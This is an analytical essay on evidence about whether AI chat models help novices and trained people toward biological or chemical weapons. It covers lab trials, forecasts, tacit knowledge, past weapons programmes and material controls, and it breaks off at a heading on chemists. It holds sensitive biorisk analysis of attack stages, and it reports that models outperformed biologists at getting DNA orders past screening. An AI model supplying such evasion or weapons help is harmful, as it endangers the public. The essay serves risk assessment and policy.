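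Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would do so. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, and at that rate the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, to 13.2%, would require roughly 350 people in each group.

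The trial is much better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The published counts are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about seven percentage points, and the team had planned for a gain of almost 22. Anyone who believed in the summer of 2025 that chat models could turn a large share of novices into competent virologists within two months should have changed their mind, but the trial gave no strong reason to reject the view that the models doubled a small chance of success.

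Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to chat models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit is the same as in the main analysis by coincidence. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that access raises the success rate. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

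These estimates deserve less weight than the planned comparison because Hong and colleagues decided to pool the tasks after seeing how few people had finished. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data can unintentionally pick one that makes the results look better. That risk seems modest here, since the team tried four statistical models and all gave broadly similar pooled estimates. They selected one by how well it predicted results it had not been fitted to.

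A bigger problem is that the pooled figure of 1.42 describes an average task and is based partly on easier work such as measuring liquids, whereas a person trying to make a virus has to complete the hard tasks too. The estimate also relies on the assumption that results in one task are informative about the others. It is a reasonable best guess for a single task, but the trial did not establish that the models helped with the whole sequence of tasks.

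### Getting further without finishing

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and checked how far each person got. A larger share of the model group completed each step, except the last step in joining DNA. For each of the four tasks, the team estimated a probability between 81% and 96% that the models helped people get further.

A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Anyone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so if a few more people in one group start, that group can lead at every later step. The estimated probabilities, which account for this dependence within each task, are noticeably less impressive.

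The result still matters because someone with more than eight weeks might turn partial progress into success. The models seem to have helped people begin, for example by suggesting an approach and a list of materials. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Saving time this way is less useful if the person then spends weeks working with the wrong materials.

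### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many readers took the trial as evidence that hands-on skill was the barrier. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compared the trial with the on-screen study by Zhang and colleagues and concluded that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology were falling faster than the physical ones.

Some of the participants' reports fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chat model, probably because some techniques are easier to show than to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

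In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis that makes hands-on skill look less important, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reviewed the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list and a suitable method for joining them. These choices take reasoning but no manual skill, so a chat model should have been especially useful.

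In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also requested extra pieces, and the notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a combination that could not work, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded. The success rate for the practical work could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original analysis.

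These figures account for all 77 people in the model group:

| What happened in the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used a combination or method that could not work | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the people who failed, 31 had an unworkable plan and 17 had a workable one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, although some participants may have made the wrong choice without the models' help. Some of the 31 might have failed in the practical work even with a good plan, so 41% is an upper estimate. The 17 did not necessarily lack manual skill, because a model may have misled some of them at a later step.

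If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group, or 32%, would have completed the DNA task. In fact, 16% did, compared with 18% of the internet group. Better advice might therefore have substantially raised the success rate on this task. It would have helped less with the core sequence, because those people would still have had to produce the virus, and only 18% of the model group did so.

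The results across tasks also suggest that hands-on skill does not explain everything. Growing cells depends heavily on careful technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. People usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group learned it in eight weeks without one. The models also seemed to help most with this task and least with joining DNA, where much of the difficulty was intellectual.

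Each explanation probably accounts for part of the failure. Wrong advice was a large part of the problem in the DNA task, but at least 59% of the people with a workable plan still failed. The reanalysis of that task also can't explain why so few people produced the virus. The trial therefore gives no firm estimate of how much a lack of hands-on skill would hold back a novice whose model always gave correct advice.

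Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and answer poorly written questions much better. Both improvements should be especially useful to novices. The team expects that trials with newer models could find more uplift. This is plausible, but so far the prediction rests on the quality of the models' advice, and Hong and colleagues' result shows how unreliable such predictions can be.

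### Why test scores overstated the help

By early 2025, o3 was outscoring most expert virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models roughly quadrupled novices' odds of a correct answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported that non-experts using models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). In the laboratory, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with and without models in completing a related sequence of tasks. Weaker models can't explain this, because participants in the Hong and Zhang studies used some of the same models.

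One reason for the gap is that experts write the test questions and include the relevant details, while a novice with a failed experiment may not know which details matter. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on a test of planning DNA work, yet the models frequently gave participants incorrect sequences and materials. Rodriguez and colleagues later found that the models were sensitive to poorly written questions, which helps explain how they could score well on the test and still give participants wrong answers.

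Participants also did not use all of the models' capabilities. The model group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of its members never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner would struggle to describe. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants may have lacked the skill to make full use of the models, even after four hours of training.

Heavier users had 1.39 times the odds of success in growing cells, but the difference was not significant (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). Hong and colleagues read this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. The result may still be compatible with the British government's finding that heavier users did better, because the interval is wide enough to include a considerable benefit.

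A benchmark closer to the actual work might have predicted some of the trouble. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, models could retrieve the genetic sequences needed for a design but struggled to complete it, for example joining the sequences in the wrong order. This resembles the planning part of the DNA task. The gap therefore partly reflects differences between kinds of test, not only the difference between working on a computer and working in a laboratory.

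OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI argues that older tests may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers. Like those tests, BioBasicsBench measures the agent working alone.

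### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their median predictions.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and models |
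|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Most forecasters expected too much of both the novices and the models. The virologists were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although a group of 17 is too small to give that explanation much support. Their overestimate still matters to the debate because developers and governments rely on experts' judgement when no trial exists.

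The forecasters also estimated the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That change is small given how surprising the trial was, but it is reasonable, because the trial tested only one kind of user with the models available in one summer, and the risk of an outbreak also depends on accidents and on people who already have the skills. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters about a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold uplift among novices to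 roughly double the overall risk.

They did not expect to see such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the model group would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how much bad advice had contributed to the failures, and they might now give higher ones.

### Running the next trial

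None of the trials with published results used a 2026 model, partly because models change faster than anyone can test them in a laboratory. In an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors notes that companies released four leading models while the trial was running. Companies often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, which doesn't leave enough time to run an eight-week trial, let alone prepare one.

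METR's essay proposes running large trials about twice a year, each with several models, and using the results to check whether the faster benchmarks can be trusted. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each release and tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial showed they were too weak. This would not work for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them.

The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of two benchmarks, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is cheap once participants have been recruited. Staff are harder to find than money, since four people had to work on this trial full-time for over a year. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. They included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through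 which Anthropic co-sponsored the work.

The co-author also warns that a trial may understate what a model can do in the real world. Participants need time to learn how to use a new model well, and other developers may take months to build tools that make it more useful. A determined person could also keep trying for more than eight weeks. The essay therefore advises policymakers not to rely on trials alone. It also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take time to build and refine.

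The 2025 results will make the next trial easier to interpret, because researchers now know roughly how many novices succeed with only the internet. A repeat of the same size would probably detect a 15-percentage-point increase in the success rate. To detect a smaller gain, the team would need more participants, more time for each task, or an outcome that more people reach. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise choosing a task that almost nobody can do without a model. That would make a large gain easy to see, but the trial would be very unlikely to detect a modest one.

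All the trials described here involved biological work, so there is no comparable evidence for chemistry. Active Site lists chemical synthesis among the skills that future trials could cover. Until someone runs such a trial, the 1.4-fold estimate should not be applied to chemical weapons, which require different skills and materials.

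## From instructions to a working weapon

A novice who completed every task in the Active Site trial would have produced a harmless virus in a laboratory that someone else had equipped and stocked. An attacker would not have that laboratory, and would still have to turn the product into something that hurts people. The fifth premise of the argument for concern is that a person can overcome these barriers. Good instructions help with some of them far more than with others.

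### What makes each stage hard

For their planning study, Gupta and colleagues divided a chemical or biological attack into eight elements. Three are decisions about what to use and whom to attack. The practical work that remains falls roughly into five stages:

- Obtaining materials is hard mainly because of other people. A seller may refuse an order or report it, and the law restricts some items.
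- Production takes technique. The maker has to get the right product reliably, often with different equipment from whatever the instructions assume.
- Scale causes new problems, because a method that works in small amounts may fail in large ones, and each failure wastes more.
- Delivery is partly an engineering problem and partly a matter of conditions that nobody controls, such as the weather.
- Avoiding detection lasts from beginning to end. Secrecy makes the other stages harder too, since the attacker can't openly hire specialists, ask for advice or run tests.

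Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, criticises most assessments of new technology for stopping at the first steps. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she writes that a biological agent is not yet a weapon and that each later stage takes different skills. According to an article from the University of Cambridge, AI's usefulness depends on the stage and on what the attacker can already do, and the move from design to physical work is "a significant pinch point".

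### How the stages combine

If every stage has to succeed, the chance of overall success is the product of the separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each p is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at the earlier ones. The table uses invented numbers for two attackers. One has a 50% chance at every stage, and the other has a 50% chance at four stages but only 1% at delivery.

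| Attacker | Without a model | If a model makes production certain | If a model improves every stage by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% at all five stages | 3.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| 50% at four stages, 1% at delivery | 0.06% | 0.13% | 0.16% |

A model that raised the chance of successful production from 50% to 100% would double either attacker's overall chance of success. That would add about three percentage points for the first attacker, but only one success per 1,600 attempts for the second. However much the model helps with the other steps, the second attacker's chance of success can't exceed 1% unless delivery improves.

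Raising the chance of success by a fifth at each of five stages, such as from 50% to 60%, multiplies the overall chance of success by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. That is more than perfect help with production alone would achieve. An improvement of this size would also be easy to miss when testing a single stage. A trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, and the largest laboratory trial so far had about 75 in each.

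The formula covers only one attempt per stage, but people can try again. Someone with a 20% chance per attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. But if each attempt carries a 5% risk of discovery, five carry a risk of about 23%. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) made a similar point in *Aum Shinrikyo*, their study of the Japanese cult. Fox News quoted their warning that "terrorists need time" and would spend it on trial and error, which brings its own risks. A model that reduced the number of failed attempts would therefore help with both production and avoiding detection.

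Nobody can replace the invented numbers with real ones. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 noted that the people who hold key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks keep it confidential, and that rules often prohibit testing. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no detailed model or empirical study of how better access to information changes the risk across the whole chain. The expert estimates in Gupta and colleagues' study can't supply the real numbers either, because the experts were judging written plans.

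### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement over these barriers is about tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 SecureBio essay by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, describes three kinds that other researchers have distinguished.

The first kind is knowledge that people could write down but usually don't. Laboratories adjust published methods to suit their own water, equipment and supplies, and rarely record the changes. A newcomer who follows the published version exactly may fail without knowing why.

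The second kind is bodily skill, which people learn through practice and observation. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of biologists who say their cells look happy. An experienced biologist recognises the look at once but can't easily explain it to someone else.

The third kind of knowledge belongs to a team. Each member knows only part of how the work gets done, and much of that knowledge is lost when the team breaks up. In the early 2000s, for example, the United States ran into technical problems and rising costs when it tried to reproduce a material for its Trident nuclear warheads after experienced specialists had retired.

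### What happened in the state programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued that a state can gather the relevant information and expertise and still fail to produce a weapon. She expanded the article into a book in 2014, drawing on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Her close collaborator Kathleen Vogel has similarly criticized analysts who focus on technology and neglect the social conditions in which people use it.

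The Soviet anthrax weapon is one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main examples. A Russian institute designed it and sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which needed five years to produce the weapon. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments, and the result still differed from the original.

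Excellent scientists faced similar delays. When the Soviet Union set up the Vector facility in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from a nearby university. They spent about five years learning weapons work, even with specialists from another facility training them. American scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that their programme needed about two decades to understand its agents well enough.

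She also asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. He said it would be easy, but after she asked him to describe each stage, he decided it was not so simple. American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. This suggests that experts can underestimate the difficulty at first, although an exercise that makes them list obstacles may also lead them to overestimate it.

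*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, including its account of how Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists and how the pressure of secrecy led both Iraq and South Africa to make poor decisions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only the American and Soviet programmes as successes, and both fell short of what their governments wanted. One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, objected that South Africa's smaller programme had succeeded at its main task, supplying weapons for assassinations.

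### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the main case of a non-state group that tried to make both chemical and biological weapons. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on its weapons programmes. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological programme the most extensive non-state one yet uncovered. The cult attempted several biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 and apparently harmed nobody. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

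The cult ran its programmes badly. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, started and revived projects on a whim. The head of the biological work had studied viruses, but the cult chose to work with bacteria. Senior members managed the projects themselves, even driving the trucks, and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

Fear of the police also interrupted the work. In 1990, officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It later moved some of its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security and lost practical knowledge in the process.

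Bleek thinks the biological programme failed as much because the cult bungled it as because the task was inherently difficult, and warns that future groups may be more competent. But he also thinks that if the cult had solved the problem that probably stopped it, several others would still have stood in its way. In terms of the table, more than one of the cult's stages was close to zero.

Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism had been a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Such warnings can attract interest. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

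### The case against the barrier

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments put far too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, they divide this supposed barrier into separate capabilities, such as choosing between methods or responding to a failure, and argue that a model can put useful guidance on each one into words.

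Brent and McKelvey cite as part of their evidence the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, learned from the internet, and kept notes on his repeated problems and how he dealt with them. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory procedures researchers use with animal viruses.

His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical chemistry alone. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people who try and fail seldom leave such a full record. He was also making an explosive, which, unlike a pathogen, doesn't have to be kept alive. Bleek notes that the man's manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but no evidence has emerged that he was able to make one.

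Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus, and judged their guidance accurate. This is evidence that the models could describe the work, including some knowledge that is usually not written down. But the published findings concern the quality of the guidance, and a novice might not have been able to follow it. In the Active Site trial, people with newer models often worked from wrong advice.

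Jia and colleagues take a different approach, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps easy skills together with hard ones, and they rank the skills by how long a person needs to learn them:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
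| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to new equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Some argue that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. Another 7,500 students, some still at school, compete each year in iGEM, an international contest in engineering living things.

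These figures are less persuasive than they look, because degree students and iGEM teams have teachers, colleagues and working laboratories, and someone working in secret would lack most of these. The Active Site trial is a closer comparison because its participants worked alone, and its results give each side some support. Many participants learned to grow cells, as Jia and colleagues would expect, but few completed the whole sequence of work.

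### Can a model teach what nobody wrote down?

The two sides partly agree. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire and is a real barrier for novices. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work side by side. Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* uses the RAND paper's definition, under which knowledge stops being tacit once somebody expresses it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such definitions are too narrow because they leave out what people do without realising it and what only a team knows.

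The practical disagreement is about troubleshooting. Someone whose experiment has failed can send a model a description or photograph of the result, try the suggested correction, and report back. By repeating this, they might gradually get the advice a colleague would have given. Rodriguez and colleagues, who reanalysed the Active Site trial, think that novices with this kind of feedback could become "good enough" at laboratory work to pose a threat.

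Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a user without the right background can't tell whether the model's correction is sound. Even a correct answer is another written instruction that takes skill to apply. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, similarly argues that people learn laboratory skills from mentors and that current AI training misses these skills. A mentor at the bench can see mistakes that the learner would never think to mention, while a chat model usually relies on the learner to report them.

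How much a model can help probably differs between the three kinds of tacit knowledge. Models seem most able to supply the kind that people could write down, and their high scores on troubleshooting tests suggest that they already contain much of it. For knowledge that comes from practice, a model can tell a person what to practise but can't replace the practice. For team knowledge, a model can fill in for some missing specialists because it covers many fields, but it can't supply the habits and adjustments a team would develop for its own equipment, which don't exist yet.

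Before chat models became an issue, Revill and Jefferson argued that information technology had partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. That description fits the evidence on chat models better than the view that the tacit knowledge barrier is intact or the view that it is a myth. How much has eroded is still uncertain, particularly for models newer than those in the laboratory trial.

### Missing knowledge or bad organisation?

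Past weapons programmes that failed are a good guide to the effect of AI only if the causes of their failure are clear. A model might have helped a great deal if people lacked knowledge, but it might have made little difference if the causes were fear, rivalry and secrecy.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley connects the two explanations. People learn and pass on tacit knowledge by working together over long periods, and a badly run programme prevents this. The Soviet Union kept its teams apart and let political officials interfere in the science. She credits much of the progress it did make to directors who found ways around the system.

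This makes it hard to apply the history to a lone attacker. He has no rivals and no subordinates who lie to him about their progress, so he would avoid some of the worst problems of the state programmes. He also has no team, so a model might help him more than it would have helped a Soviet institute full of virologists, but he starts from a much weaker position.

It is also hard to decide what counts as failure. Hymans complained that the book has no precise definition of a programme's success, so readers can't tell whether the barriers would stop a crude weapon. Armies want weapons that they can aim and that won't harm their own troops, but a group that only wants to kill many people can ignore those requirements. His example was a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, which he thought might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town.

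Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident involving an unfinished product. By her definition, a group has a biological weapon only when it can deliver an agent to cause mass casualties. Her reply answers the question about definitions but doesn't fully address Hymans's concern, because an agent can be useless to an army and still be extremely dangerous. But a large state had spent decades building the programme that caused the leak, so the accident is weak evidence of what a few people could do.

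Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, argued that the Soviet programme's failure to engineer new agents is a poor test of whether the technology could work, because the programme had so many problems. Past failures likewise can't rule out that a competent group with good advice, including advice from AI, would do much better.

### Why chemistry is different

The cult Aum Shinrikyo pursued both chemical and biological weapons, with the same leader, money and poor organisation. Poor organisation alone therefore can't explain why it produced a lethal chemical agent but no effective biological one.

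Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study of the cult, thought the difference lay in the kind of skill required. Growing bacteria takes a feel for the work, he said, whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". Living organisms also vary, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says experience with one agent is little help with the next, so a group that switches agents after a failure, as Aum did in its biological programme, has to start learning again.

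The comparison is imperfect because the people involved had different training and the cult could buy the equipment and materials for its chemical work on the open market. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect only in 1997, so a similar group would face stricter controls now.

Tacit knowledge seems to be the larger barrier for biological weapons, while materials, quantity, safe handling and delivery matter more for chemical ones. Despite the cult's wealth, Aum's sarin attacks killed far fewer people than it wanted, so having a lethal chemical wasn't enough. The chemical plans in the study by Gupta and colleagues fit this pattern, because their instructions were good but their estimated chance of delivery was low.

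If this is right, written advice covers more of what an attacker needs to know for chemical weapons than for biological ones, and a jailbroken model could be more help in producing them. Controls on materials would also matter more for chemical weapons. Both inferences rest mainly on the case of one cult and on expert opinion.

### Controls outside the model

Controls on materials still work when a model's safeguards fail. For chemicals, the main one is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers almost every country. Governments must declare certain activities with listed chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit the sites. These rules are meant to let industry use the chemicals while making them harder to divert. Critics say the OPCW has paid too much attention to former weapons sites and too little to civilian ones.

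Many governments also require licences to export sensitive chemicals, organisms and equipment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such rules help even when they don't stop a purchase. A secret programme may have to combine equipment from several suppliers that was never meant to work together, and each mismatch gives its staff another problem to solve.

In biology, one of the main controls is DNA synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order check the requested sequence and the customer, so that people can't buy the genetic material of a dangerous organism. Many suppliers began doing this voluntarily. In 2024, the US government published a framework that required recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers who screen, but it didn't cover private buyers. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework.

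The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants its members to add on-site inspections, partly because the threat of a visit can disrupt a programme even if the inspectors find nothing. Aum's reaction to the arrests in 1990 is an example. She is more cautious about regulating AI, and wants researchers to first observe what working scientists can and can't do with it.

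Outside controls are valuable because an attacker has to succeed at every stage. If a model doubles the chance of success at production, a control that halves the chance of obtaining materials cancels the gain. But the same model might also weaken that control. In the ABC-Bench agent tasks, leading models did better than biologists at getting sequences past DNA screening, so a model that helped with production might also make materials easier to obtain unless suppliers improved their checks.

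Controls also work better against some attackers than others. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. The analysis suggests that cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker but would mostly fail against a state, which other countries would have to deter.

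## Trained users and reported misuse

A trained biologist faces lower barriers than a beginner because they have practised the techniques, have access to equipment, and can order supplies without attracting much attention. But the largest laboratory trial recruited novices, and developers' lower thresholds concern people with only a basic technical background. One objection to this focus is that a model could make trained people more dangerous first, and testing beginners would not reveal this.

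### The case for watching trained people

The same improvement can add far more to a trained person's chance of success than to a novice's. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance at each of an attack's five stages and a biologist has a 60% chance. A model that raises each chance by a fifth, to 12% and 72%, multiplies both overall chances by about 2.5. The novice's overall chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 2.5 in 100,000, while the biologist's rises from 8% to 19%.

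Trained people may also benefit sooner than novices. In the Active Site trial, many novices worked from advice they could not tell was wrong. A biologist would catch some of those mistakes and ask better questions, so a model that still makes errors could help a biologist before it helps a novice. Trained people may therefore have benefited for years before a trial finds any gain among novices.

Two past cases give the argument some support. American investigators concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme also had scientific training, although the programme failed.

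### Fewer people, less need and more controls

But trained people are rare. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause a deadly epidemic if they could, regardless of training. A country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology PhDs would then have, on average, about 300 such people without a biology PhD and 0.2 with one. The table applies the invented chances above to these numbers and adds a more capable novice, with a 20% chance at each stage.

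| Who tries | Number | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists, 60% per stage | 0.2 | 7.8% | 19.3% | 0.023 |
| Novices, 10% per stage | 300 | 0.001% | 0.0025% | 0.0045 |
| Novices, 20% per stage | 300 | 0.032% | 0.080% | 0.14 |

If novices have a 10% chance at each stage, the biologists add about five times as many successes as the novices. If novices have a 20% chance, the novices add about six times as many as the biologists. Nobody knows these chances well enough to say which group matters more. The calculation also treats training and intent as unrelated, which is wrong for governments and organised groups, because they recruit scientists.

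*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy percent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main danger was that AI lowers the barrier for less-skilled actors and states.

Another reply is that trained people need less help. Anthropic partly accepted this in its April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Experts can already find credible routes to catastrophic harm, so a feasible plan from an expert is weak evidence about what the model contributed. The company therefore relied mainly on experts' ratings of how much the model had added. But most biologists are expert in only a narrow area. A capable scientist working just outside their specialty has the bench skills but lacks some of the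 knowledge, which is what a model can most easily supply.

Existing controls may also reach trained people more easily. Trained people usually work for institutions with safety rules, and their colleagues might notice strange experiments. AI companies can also check who they are. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations have to apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Such checks are weaker against a trusted employee with a grievance, and a state weapons programme can supply genuine credentials.

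### Trials with biologists

Anthropic has published several trials with trained people. In the April 2026 virology trial, biologists with a model scored significantly higher than those with only the internet. People produced 28 of the 33 submissions, and a model working alone produced the other five. The main comparison was between 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview and six who had only the internet, so the estimate of the benefit is imprecise.

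Graders also checked each protocol for 18 critical mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic reported an average of 4.3 such mistakes for people using Mythos Preview and 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol had two, so none would have worked as written. The participants missed these mistakes even though they were PhD-level biologists with 16 hours to work. An experienced virologist might still spot and correct the last few in the lab, so partial help could matter more to a trained person.

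Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical mistakes, about the same as the biologists who used it, so the biologists don't seem to have added much. Zhang and colleagues found that novices, by contrast, often did worse than the models they were using. Five runs by the model alone are too few to settle whether the biologists improved on it, and the participants had no background in biological weapons or defence.

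Evidence on who gains most is mixed, since the people who get the most new information from a model may also be the least able to check it. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people are also worse at noticing errors outside their own field. In September, Anthropic reported that people who knew how to challenge Claude Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

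Anthropic has also examined whether a model can replace specialist knowledge. In June, six PhD-level biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using chat models, worked on protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Anthropic reported that two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams, and concluded that access to Claude Mythos 5 seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If the ranking were random, general teams would take the top two places one time in five. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist.

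No team in either exercise worked without a model, so the results can't show how much of the gap the model closed. The teams spent 16 hours on work that the June graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Even if that estimate is far too high, the time saved would be large. But the estimate covers research planning, and a person who planned faster would still have to do the experiments.

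In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* went further than these trials, stating that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, including capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". None of the trials above compared Claude with another company's model, so they can't show that these capabilities are unavailable elsewhere. In September, the median biology expert gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields.

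All these results come from written work. A laboratory trial with trained people would be a better test, but experts differ so much in experience that two small groups might be poorly matched. Researchers could instead give each person two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare that person's two results. Half of the participants would use the model first. The weakness of this design is that those participants might apply what they had learned from the model to the second task.

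### Trials with chemists

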